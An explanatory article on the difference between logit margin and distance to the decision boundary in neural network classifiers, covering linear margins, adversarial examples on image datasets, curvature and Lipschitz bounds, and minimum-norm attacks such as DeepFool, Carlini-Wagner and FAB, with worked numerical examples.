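# Distance to the Decision Boundary and Logit Margin in Neural Networks

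## What is a logit margin, and what is the distance to the decision boundary?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. The logit margin and the distance to the decision boundary are two measures of how secure that assignment is. The logit margin is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. In the simplest classifiers, the two measures increase and decrease together, and machine learning researchers have long used the word "margin" for both. In deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple operations, one can be large while the other is small. For example, a network can give an image's class a probability close to one, yet predict a different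 class after a change too small for a person to see.

### Logits and the logit margin

A neural network classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 7, 4 and 1 become probabilities of about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%.

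Write zᵢ(x) for the logit of class i at the input x. If i is the correct class, the logit margin is

m(x) = zᵢ(x) − (the largest zⱼ(x) among the other classes j).

With logits of 7, 4 and 1, the margin is 3 if the first class is correct and −3 if the second is. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that the margin is positive exactly when the classifier is right. When the correct label is unknown, one can still use the gap between the two largest logits, which is how *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) defines the margin. That gap is never negative, so it shows only how far the top class leads, not whether the prediction is correct.

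A large logit margin guarantees that the leading class has a high probability. With K classes and a margin of m, that probability is at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ), so a margin of 10 among ten classes gives more than 99.9%. A prediction is usually called "confident" when this probability is high.

### The decision boundary and the distance to it

An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is where the regions meet. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define it for each pair of classes i and j as the set of inputs where zᵢ(x) = zⱼ(x). With more than two classes, some of these ties don't affect the prediction because a third class scores higher than both. Xu and colleagues instead define the boundary of a class as the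 set of inputs where its logit margin is zero, so only ties for the top score count.

The distance from x to the boundary is the size of the smallest displacement δ for which x + δ lies on the boundary. Size is measured by a norm, a rule for assigning a length to a vector, and two norms are common. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a displacement can change every pixel and still have a small ℓ∞ norm if it changes none of them by much. Distances measured in different norms can't be compared directly. For example, changing each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01 gives a displacement with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.

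Margins can be measured in a network's output or in its input, and Elsayed and colleagues write that "despite similar naming, the two are very different". One difference is how hard they are to compute. A single pass through the network gives the logit margin exactly. Finding the distance to the decision boundary means searching every direction around the input, which is intractable to do exactly for deep networks, so researchers estimate or bound it.

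### The linear case

For a linear classifier no search is necessary. Each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, zᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, so the gap between two classes is linear too:

g(x) = zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x) = w·x + b, with w = wᵢ − wⱼ and b = bᵢ − bⱼ.

Adding δ to the input changes the gap by w·δ. To reach the boundary, δ has to cancel the gap, which means w·δ = −g(x), and the question is how short such a δ can be. Hölder's inequality answers it. For any δ, the size of w·δ is at most ‖δ‖ₚ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ‖w‖_q is called the dual norm. Hence no δ shorter than |g(x)|/‖w‖_q can reach the boundary. One of exactly that length does, so

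distance = |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Elsayed and colleagues derive the formula for general norms, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, base a method for deep networks on it.

If w = (3, 4) and there is no constant term, the score g(x) = w·x, which is the gap between the two logits, equals 3·2 + 4·1 = 10 at the input x = (2, 1). The ℓ2 norm of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 10/5 = 2. The shortest path runs opposite to w and meets the boundary at (0.8, −0.6), where 3·0.8 − 4·0.6 = 0. The ℓ1 norm of w is 3 + 4 = 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 10/7, or about 1.43. The smallest displacement in the ℓ∞ norm lowers both coordinates by 10/7 and ends at (4/7, −3/7), a different point on the boundary.

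Now multiply w by 10. The score becomes 100, but the norms grow by the same factor, to 50 and 70, and both distances stay where they were. The line 30x₁ + 40x₂ = 0 is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. Only the confidence has changed, as the softmax probabilities show:

| Weights w | Score at (2, 1) | Probability of the leading class | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 1 | 73% | 2 | 10/7 |
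| (3, 4) | 10 | 99.995% | 2 | 10/7 |
| (30, 40) | 100 | 100%, short by about 4 × 10⁻⁴² of a percentage point | 2 | 10/7 |

Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, call the correctly signed score the functional margin and observe that scaling up w and b can make it arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. To remove this dependence on scale, they divide by the length of w. For a linear classifier, the result is the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, which they call the geometric margin. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, likewise describes the distance to a linear boundary as "exactly a normalized margin".

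A deep network's logits can be rescaled in the same way. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by 10 multiplies every logit by 10 without moving the boundary. A raw logit margin is therefore of little use for comparing two networks. Theorists commonly use a normalized margin instead, which is the logit margin divided by some measure of the size of the network's weights. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) describes a well-known choice of divisor, the product of the layers' spectral norms (a layer's spectral norm is the most its weight matrix can stretch a vector). Normalizing removes the arbitrary scale, but outside the linear case it does not turn the margin into a distance, because the divisor is the same for every input while the steepness of the network's scores varies from input to input.

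For a linear classifier with more than two classes, the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of the ratios (zᵢ − zⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖_q over all classes j other than the predicted class i. The class with the second-highest logit does not always give the smallest ratio. Suppose the predicted class's logit exceeds class A's by 2, with a weight difference of norm 1, and class B's by 3, with a weight difference of norm 3. The logit margin is 2, set by A, but the nearest boundary is the one with B, at distance 1. With two classes, distance is strictly proportional to the logit margin because the same w applies to every input.

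### How "large margin" came to mean one thing, and then several

The theory of margins developed around two-class linear classifiers, with the support vector machine (SVM) as the central example. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-vector networks*, define the optimal hyperplane as the linear decision function with the largest margin between the two classes. The support vectors are the few training points that determine its position. If the hyperplane separates the training data without error, the expected probability of a mistake on a new example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The dimension of the space does not appear in this bound, which made wide separation seem like a reason for good performance on new data.

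Training an SVM ties the score to distance even more closely. The scale of w is arbitrary, so the method fixes it by requiring a score of at least 1 in absolute value at every training point, with equality at the support vectors. The smallest distance from a training point to the boundary is then 1/‖w‖₂, so maximizing that distance is the same as minimizing ‖w‖₂.

For a linear classifier, once the scale of the weights is fixed, the score is proportional to the distance from the boundary. Ng and Ma introduce confidence first as a score far above zero and then as a point far from the separating line. A larger distance also makes the prediction more robust, since no change to the input smaller than that distance can flip it. So "large margin" could refer to confidence, robustness or good performance on new data, and people working with linear models had little reason to distinguish confidence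 from robustness.

Work on deep networks inherited the word "margin" and applied it to several different quantities. Mouton complains that authors use it interchangeably for output margins, input margins and hidden margins (distances in the space of a network's intermediate activations). In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang and colleagues (2018) measure distances at the hidden layers. They also have to normalize, because multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant scales the distances at the layer in between by that constant. Distance in the input space doesn't have this problem because it depends only on which inputs receive which label.

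| Work | What "margin" denotes |
|---|---|
| Ng and Ma | The signed score (functional), or that score divided by the weight norm (geometric) |
| *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* | The largest output minus the second largest |
| Elsayed and colleagues | The smallest distance from any training point to the boundary |
| Jiang and colleagues | The distance to the boundary from an input's representation at a chosen layer |
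| Xu and colleagues | The distance from one input to the boundary, with "logit margin" kept for the score gap |

### Adversarial examples and the measurement of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. In images, the change can be so small that the two versions look identical (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026). A correctly classified input has an adversarial example close by exactly when its distance to the decision boundary is small.

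*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013, is one of two early reports from that year. It considers an attacker who wants a malicious file to pass a detector. Earlier attacks covered linear classifiers and a restricted family of others. This one follows the gradient of the detector's score, so it also applies to SVMs with curved boundaries and to neural networks. The paper demonstrates it on handwritten digits and on malware in PDF files. The attack treats score and distance separately, lowering the score as far as possible while keeping the input within a maximum distance of the original. Barely crossing the boundary would be enough to evade detection, but a defender could undo that by slightly adjusting the threshold.

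Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an approximate search for the smallest ℓ2 change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, two networks with two hidden layers misclassified about 1.6% of test images. Average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to make them misclassify every training image. A linear classifier with a test error of 7.4% needed 0.062, so the networks were much more accurate, but their decision boundaries were essentially no farther from the images. Larger random noise, at 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors in either network, so the nearby boundary lies in particular directions that random noise rarely follows. Linear classifiers have the same problem, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014)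 point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, although readers often took the result for a flaw specific to deep networks.

Robustness tests usually fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. If an attack always found a misclassified input within the budget when one existed, robust accuracy would equal the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and lie farther than ε from the boundary. Real attacks can miss some of these inputs, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but never too low.

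Adversarial training fits a network to inputs perturbed within the budget to raise the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce), whereas standard training uses only unchanged inputs. Zhao writes adversarial training as an inner search for the worst perturbation of each input, nested inside an outer search for weights that perform well even on those perturbed inputs.

Another way to make a network robust is to limit its Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. For the linear score w·x + b, this constant is the dual norm of w, so the 5 in the worked example is the score's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm. When the constant is known, a logit margin does imply a minimum distance to the decision boundary.

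Much of the experimental work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual limit on a perturbation is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change each one by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A perturbation that changes every value by the maximum amount has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

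Xu and colleagues report both accuracies at this budget for two partly trained copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. The copy with standard training reached 85% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The copy with adversarial training reached 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy against a 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. Essentially every test image that the copy with standard training classified correctly therefore lay within 8/255 of the boundary.

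## How can a confident prediction lie close to the decision boundary?

Confidence depends only on the logit margin at the input, but the distance to the decision boundary also depends on how fast the margin shrinks as the input changes. If a margin of 10 shrinks by 5 per unit of distance, the boundary is about 2 units away. If it shrinks by 300 per unit, the prediction is just as confident, but the boundary is only about a thirtieth of a unit away.

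### The first-order estimate

In a linear classifier the slope is the same everywhere, so dividing the score by the dual norm of the weights gives the exact distance. A deep network's slope varies from place to place, but near a given input a linear approximation may still be good. Let m(x) be the logit margin of a correctly classified input, and let ∇m(x) be its gradient, the list of its rates of change with respect to each input value. For a small displacement δ,

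m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ.

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the linear problem again, with ∇m(x) in place of w, so the same formula applies:

distance ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖_q,

where ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that measures the displacement. With more than two classes, one works out this ratio for each rival class and takes the smallest, as in the linear case. Like the distance itself, the estimate doesn't change if all the logits are rescaled.

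### An example with 3,072 input values

Suppose a two-class linear classifier takes CIFAR-10 images, with their 3,072 values scaled from 0 to 1, and gives each value a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. For one image the logit margin is 10, so the classifier assigns the predicted class a probability of 99.995%. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 3,072 × 0.1 = 307.2. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is therefore 10/307.2, or about 8.3/255, which is barely more than the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

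Changing one value by 8.3/255 moves the score by only about 0.003. In an ordinary image the positive and negative contributions largely cancel, which is why the score is only 10. An attacker can make every change lower the score by decreasing each value with a positive weight and increasing each value with a negative one. The 3,072 changes of about 0.003 then lower the score by a total of 10.

Random noise doesn't add up like this. If coin tosses decide whether each value rises or falls by 8.3/255, the standard deviation of the change in the score is only about 0.18. A change of the same size in the worst direction moves the score √3072, or about 55, times as far. The table shows both effects for several sizes of change.

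| Change to each value | Margin after the worst-case change | Probability of the original class after it | Standard deviation of the score under random sign noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 5.2 | 99.4% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 | 59% | 0.17 |
| 16/255 | −9.3 | 0.009% | 0.35 |

At a perturbation size of 16/255, the classifier's confidence in the wrong class is almost as high as its original confidence in the right one. This happens because the logit margin falls steeply as the perturbation grows, so it soon reaches zero at the decision boundary and keeps falling just as fast beyond it.

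### Random directions and worst-case directions

The same square root appears for Euclidean distances. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that in a linear classifier with n input values, the distance to the boundary along a random direction is typically on the order of √n times the shortest distance. They also considered an attacker limited to a random subspace of k dimensions, for whom the shortest distance to the boundary is about √(n/k) times the overall shortest. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest, which may still be invisible in a large photograph.

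Both results extend to nonlinear classifiers if the boundaries between the predicted class and its nearby rivals are flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(n/k) rule on four image networks, using 1,000 images per network. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the average distance was 1.04 to 1.10 times the distance the rule predicts. The shortest distances came from an approximate search, so they could be somewhat too long. Still, the agreement helps explain how networks can withstand visible random noise but fail under a much smaller, deliberately chosen change, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed on MNIST.

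### When curvature makes the estimate fail

The first-order estimate uses only the slope at x. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so their logits are piecewise linear in the input. If the ball around x with the estimated distance as its radius lies within one linear piece, the estimate is exact. Otherwise the slope can change on the way to the boundary. The estimate is too large if the slope steepens and can be too small if it flattens.

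Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out the effect for a function that is well approximated by a quadratic. Their bounds concern the loss, but the same algebra applies to the logit margin. Let s be the ℓ2 norm of the margin's gradient at x, and let ν > 0 be the greatest rate at which the margin's descent can steepen along a straight line. Then

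ℓ2 distance ≥ (s/ν) × (√(1 + 2νm(x)/s²) − 1).

When νm(x)/s² is small, the lower bound on the distance is close to the first-order estimate, m(x)/s. When this ratio is large, the boundary can be much closer than that estimate. With m(x) = 1, s = 1 and ν = 4, the first-order estimate is 1 and the bound is 0.5. The distance is exactly 0.5 if the direction of steepest descent is also the direction of greatest curvature. In a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, the gradient of the loss tended to align with the loss's direction of greatest curvature, with an average cosine of 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

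Comparing attacks shows the effect. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changes every input value by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. For a two-class linear classifier, this single step is the worst possible perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-18 with standard training, at a budget of 4/255, and accuracy fell to 38.0%. A PGD attack, which recomputes the gradient at each of 20 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.2%. So for more than a third of the images, an adversarial example existed within the budget, but the gradient at the starting point did not lead to it. After a few rounds of further training on adversarial examples, accuracy was 61.0% under the single-step attack and 56.9% under PGD, so the initial gradient had become a much better guide.

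A small gradient at the input therefore doesn't guarantee that the decision boundary is far away. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) explains that if the curvature is high, the gradient can grow quickly nearby, and the network is robust only to very small changes. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are a poor guide for attacks, so the network looks more robust than it is.

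### A lower bound from the Lipschitz constant

Replacing the slope at the input with the steepest slope in its neighbourhood turns the estimate into a guarantee. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derives a bound this way. Let c be the predicted class, j another class, and gⱼ = z_c − zⱼ the difference between their logits. For a radius R, let Lⱼ be the local Lipschitz constant of gⱼ, which is the largest value of ‖∇gⱼ(y)‖_q over all points y within distance R of x.

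The change in gⱼ along a straight path is the sum of the slopes along it, and by Hölder's inequality a displacement δ no longer than R can lower gⱼ by at most Lⱼ‖δ‖ₚ. To make the two classes tie, it has to lower gⱼ by the whole of gⱼ(x). Therefore

distance ≥ the smaller of R and min over j of gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ.

The cap at R is necessary because Lⱼ covers only the slopes inside the ball. A larger R raises the cap but can also increase Lⱼ, so one picks the R that gives the best bound. For a linear classifier, Lⱼ is the same everywhere and the bound equals the true distance. In the example above, Lⱼ is 307.2, which gives 8.3/255 again.

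The theorem requires logits with continuous derivatives, and Hein and Andriushchenko used a smooth substitute for ReLU in their networks. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the generalized gradients that extend local Lipschitz constants to functions with kinks.

The bound is much more useful with a local Lipschitz constant than with a global one. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat around the data and change sharply between classes, and those sharp transitions would determine the global constant. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local bounds on the constant were up to eight times smaller than global ones. A local constant is hard to compute in a deep network. Wu and Yu, in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, estimated it as the largest gradient norm among 51,200 random points around each input. This estimate has no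 guarantee, since the sample can miss the steepest point. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to include curvature explicitly, and allows individual logits to be strongly curved as long as their differences are not.

A factor of √2 appears when the constant describes the whole logit vector instead of one difference. Suppose that moving the input by an ℓ2 distance t moves the logit vector by an ℓ2 distance of at most Kt. If the vector moves by a length of 1, the gap between two logits changes most when one falls by 1/√2 and the other rises by 1/√2, for a total of √2. Put differently, the gap is the dot product of the logit vector with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, and that vector has length √2. Each logit difference therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2K, and

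ℓ2 distance ≥ m(x) / (√2K).

With K = 1 and a margin of 10, the guaranteed distance to the boundary is about 7.07. If the constant K is known only for each logit separately, the guarantee drops to m(x)/(2K), or 5, because one logit could fall at the full rate while the other rises just as fast. Some networks have a small constant by design, which proves that a confident prediction is far from the boundary. A large constant doesn't prove that the boundary is close, because these guarantees are only lower bounds.

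### Linearity in many dimensions

A slope can be steep just because an input has many values. If n weights have an average size of a, an ℓ∞ change of ε can move a linear score by as much as εan, which grows with n even though no single value changes by more than ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had attributed them to extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose units such as ReLU because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier, and on this account the networks share the weakness of linear classifiers.

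The evidence was how many errors a single step along the sign of the gradient caused. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the step raised the error rate of a linear classifier separating 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The same kind of network trained with random noise on its inputs still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, which would be expected if random noise seldom changes the score much.

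The results for linear classifiers prove that linearity is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it causes them in deep networks, since one large step can cross the boundary even if the slope changes many times on the way. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method to find every point along a straight line where a network passes from one linear piece to another. They reported that images and their adversarial versions lie in different pieces, contrary to what the linear explanation assumes. This rules out exact linearity, but a network could still be roughly linear if the many changes in slope are small.

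The findings on curvature are a more serious problem for the claim that networks are too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that further training on adversarial examples made the loss much closer to linear around images. Training with a direct penalty on curvature raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%. A network whose loss is nearly linear can therefore be robust, provided the slope is gentle. The linear explanation is still right that many small effects add up, but it doesn't explain why training leaves the individual weights large enough for the sum to matter.

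### Gradients that grow with the number of inputs

Under the formula εan, vulnerability grows in proportion to n only if the weights stay the same size as n increases. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the weights get smaller. Networks usually start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, which keeps signals from fading or exploding from layer to layer. A typical first-layer weight therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and the magnitudes of n such weights add up to something proportional to √n.

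They proved this for a wide class of networks at initialization, including fully connected and convolutional ones. They assumed that the weights have mean zero and are independent between layers, and that each ReLU unit is inactive half the time regardless of the weights. Under these assumptions, the ℓ2 norm of a logit's gradient doesn't depend on n, and its ℓ1 norm, which governs ℓ∞ attacks, grows like √n. The number and arrangement of layers make almost no difference. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-18, in which some connections skip layers.

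Training breaks the rule's assumptions, so experiments are needed to test whether the rule still holds afterward. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. After training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew linearly with √n, and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on images without adversarial perturbations stayed the same. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this dependence on image size and, when strong enough, removed it.

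The enlarged images contain no new information, so the task doesn't require the extra vulnerability. A network could divide the weight on each original pixel value equally among its copies, which would leave the outputs, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient and the ℓ∞ distance unchanged, but standard training evidently doesn't find this solution.

The loss gradient is an imperfect substitute for the margin's gradient because it shrinks as confidence grows. In a two-class network with a margin of 10, it is only about 0.005% as large. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also measured how often attacks changed the prediction, and across networks trained in several ways, this rate rose almost in step with the average gradient norm. These attacks were limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. Curvature has less effect over such a short distance, which probably explains why gradient norms predicted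 the attacks' success so well, even though a single gradient step missed so many adversarial examples at 4/255.

During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, which is a clue to where the steep slopes come from. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training points, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialization.

### Data that leave some slopes unconstrained

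Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for a simple case. Images occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. In CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance. The proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a linear subspace and that gradient descent trains only the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network. Every update to a unit's weights is then a linear combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes. That part has no effect on the network's output for the training data, but an attacker can use it to change the output by moving an input off the subspace.

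If the inputs have n dimensions, q of them perpendicular to the data, and a fraction r of the hidden units is active at some point on the subspace, the perpendicular part of the gradient has an ℓ2 norm of at least √(rq/(2n)) with high probability. A second theorem shows that a perturbation perpendicular to the data flips the prediction. Its direction is the same for every input of a given class, and its length is at most proportional to the network's output. In this setting, a larger logit margin allows a longer distance to the boundary, but training cannot reduce the slope perpendicular to the data.

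The theorems describe scaling in very high dimensions and are not very informative about images of ordinary size. For CIFAR-10, with 216 data dimensions and half the units active, the guaranteed slope is about 0.48, less than a tenth of the ℓ2 slope in the worked example. The second theorem's conditions would allow at most eight hidden units. For a network that small, with an output of 10 and a quarter of the units active and favouring the other class, the theorem would guarantee only a perturbation shorter than about 470. An image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most about 55. Melamed and colleagues describe the restriction on the number of units as a limitation of their proof technique.

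Experiments by Melamed and colleagues are better evidence that the mechanism matters in practice. If leftover initial weights bring the boundary close, starting with smaller weights should move it away. They tested this with three-layer networks on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, shrinking only the first layer's initial weights. Both attacks perpendicular to the data and unrestricted attacks then needed larger perturbations. An ℓ2 penalty on the weights, which shrinks the unused part at every step, had a similar effect on small artificial datasets. Neither remedy necessarily works in deep networks, where, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note, reducing all the initial weights would make the signal vanish and training impossible.

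The same mechanism may account for the √n growth on enlarged images. Copying pixels confines the data to a 3,072-dimensional subspace, however large the enlarged image is, and weights that sum to zero across the copies of a pixel have no effect on any training image. Real photographs fit the assumption that data lie in a subspace less well. They vary slightly in almost every direction, so training gets at least some information about the slopes in those directions.

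Low-dimensional data also explain only part of the vulnerability. In the MNIST experiment, smaller initial weights had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace, where training does shape the slopes. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) analyses perturbations within the subspace separately from those perpendicular to it. Vulnerability within the subspace must come from what the network learns from the data, including any bias of the training algorithm toward some solutions.

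## How is the distance to the boundary measured?

Researchers can rarely compute the exact distance to the decision boundary for a large network, but they can bound it from both sides. The length of any perturbation that changes the prediction is an upper bound, because the boundary can't be farther away than an input on its other side. A proof that no perturbation shorter than r changes the prediction gives a lower bound of r. A failed attack gives neither bound, since the search may have missed an adversarial example.

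Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete. One pass through the network is enough to check a proposed example, but finding one can be as hard as finding values that make a Boolean formula true, because for any formula one can build a ReLU network whose output changes only for such values. This is a worst-case result, and the networks in the proof need not resemble trained ones. Still, computing the distance exactly takes a great deal of computation in practice.

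### DeepFool

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats the linear calculation until the prediction changes. Each round has three steps:

1. Replace the logits with their linear approximations at the current point.
2. Use the first-order estimate to find the rival class whose linearized boundary is nearest.
3. Move to the closest point on that boundary.

If the network still predicts the original class, the next round starts from the new point. With two classes, this iteration is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. The steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, so the method lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% at the end.

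On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 12% for the fast gradient sign method. The search that Szegedy and colleagues had used averaged 2.4%, but it took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took about one second.

DeepFool searches for a nearby point on the boundary, which isn't necessarily the nearest one. The earlier example had a margin of 1, a slope of 1 and a curvature of 4. Along the steepest direction, the margin at distance t is 1 − t − 2t², so the boundary is at t = 0.5. DeepFool uses only the initial slope to choose its first step, so it moves 1 unit. The margin there is −2, so the prediction has changed and the search stops. The resulting upper bound is twice the true distance, before the extra 2% is added. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the method as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the shortest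 perturbation.

### Searching for shorter perturbations

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the search into a trade-off between size and success. Their ℓ2 attack picks a target class and minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ),

where f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's logit, or zero once the target leads. Running the attack for every wrong class and keeping the shortest result gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If the constant c is too small, the perturbation never changes the prediction. If c is too large, the search rushes across the boundary and ends up with an unnecessarily long perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore find c by binary search. In their comparison of possible objectives, they tried 20 values of c per attack, with 10,000 gradient steps for each.

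They use logits because the usual training loss is almost flat around a confidently classified image. They measured an average loss gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits the whole path between them, but the target class's logit changes almost linearly along that path.

Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the average measured ℓ2 distance to the nearest wrong class from DeepFool's 2.11 to 1.36 on MNIST, and from 0.85 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10. DeepFool had therefore overestimated the CIFAR-10 distance by a factor of at least five. Some of the new perturbations were so small that rounding to whole pixel values could undo them, so Carlini and Wagner checked the attacks after rounding. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they could make the network assign an image any label they chose by changing only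 the lowest bit of each pixel value.

The search for c makes the Carlini-Wagner attack slow. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images. Their attack, DDN, has no such constant. At each iteration, it takes a gradient step and then rescales the perturbation to an ℓ2 length slightly smaller than before if the current point is already adversarial, or slightly larger if it isn't. The search therefore moves back and forth across the boundary while the direction improves. DDN took less than 10 minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with over 35 hours for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and found shorter perturbations.

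DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to the ℓ∞ norm, the ℓ1 norm and the ℓ0 "norm", which counts changed values. Its attack, FMN, treats the current length as a maximum, so the perturbation can be shorter. This matters most for sparse perturbations, because rescaling at every step hinders the search for a good direction. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets the maximum to the length already used plus a first-order estimate of the remaining distance. After that, it raises or lowers the maximum by a percentage that shrinks over the run, so the perturbation oscillates less and less around the boundary.

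*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, which linearizes the boundary as DeepFool does but biases the search toward the original image. At each step, FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the linearized boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Whenever it finds an adversarial example, it moves 10% of the way back toward the original image and continues from there.

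In the quadratic example, this corrects DeepFool's mistake. From t = 1, FAB moves back to 0.9, where the margin is −1.52 and its slope is −4.6. The new linear estimate puts the boundary at 0.9 − 1.52/4.6, or about 0.57. That point is also adversarial, and another round gives 0.5001. This calculation leaves out a small deliberate overshoot in each step. In a real network, the input can move in many directions, so FAB can still end at a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. Restarting from random points near the image reduces this risk.

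### Tests at a fixed budget

PGD only searches for an adversarial example within a distance ε of the input. After each step up the loss gradient, it moves any point that has left this region back to the edge. Rony and colleagues explain that this is easier than finding the closest adversarial example because projecting a point onto a region of known size is simple, while there is no simple way to project it onto the region where the network predicts another class.

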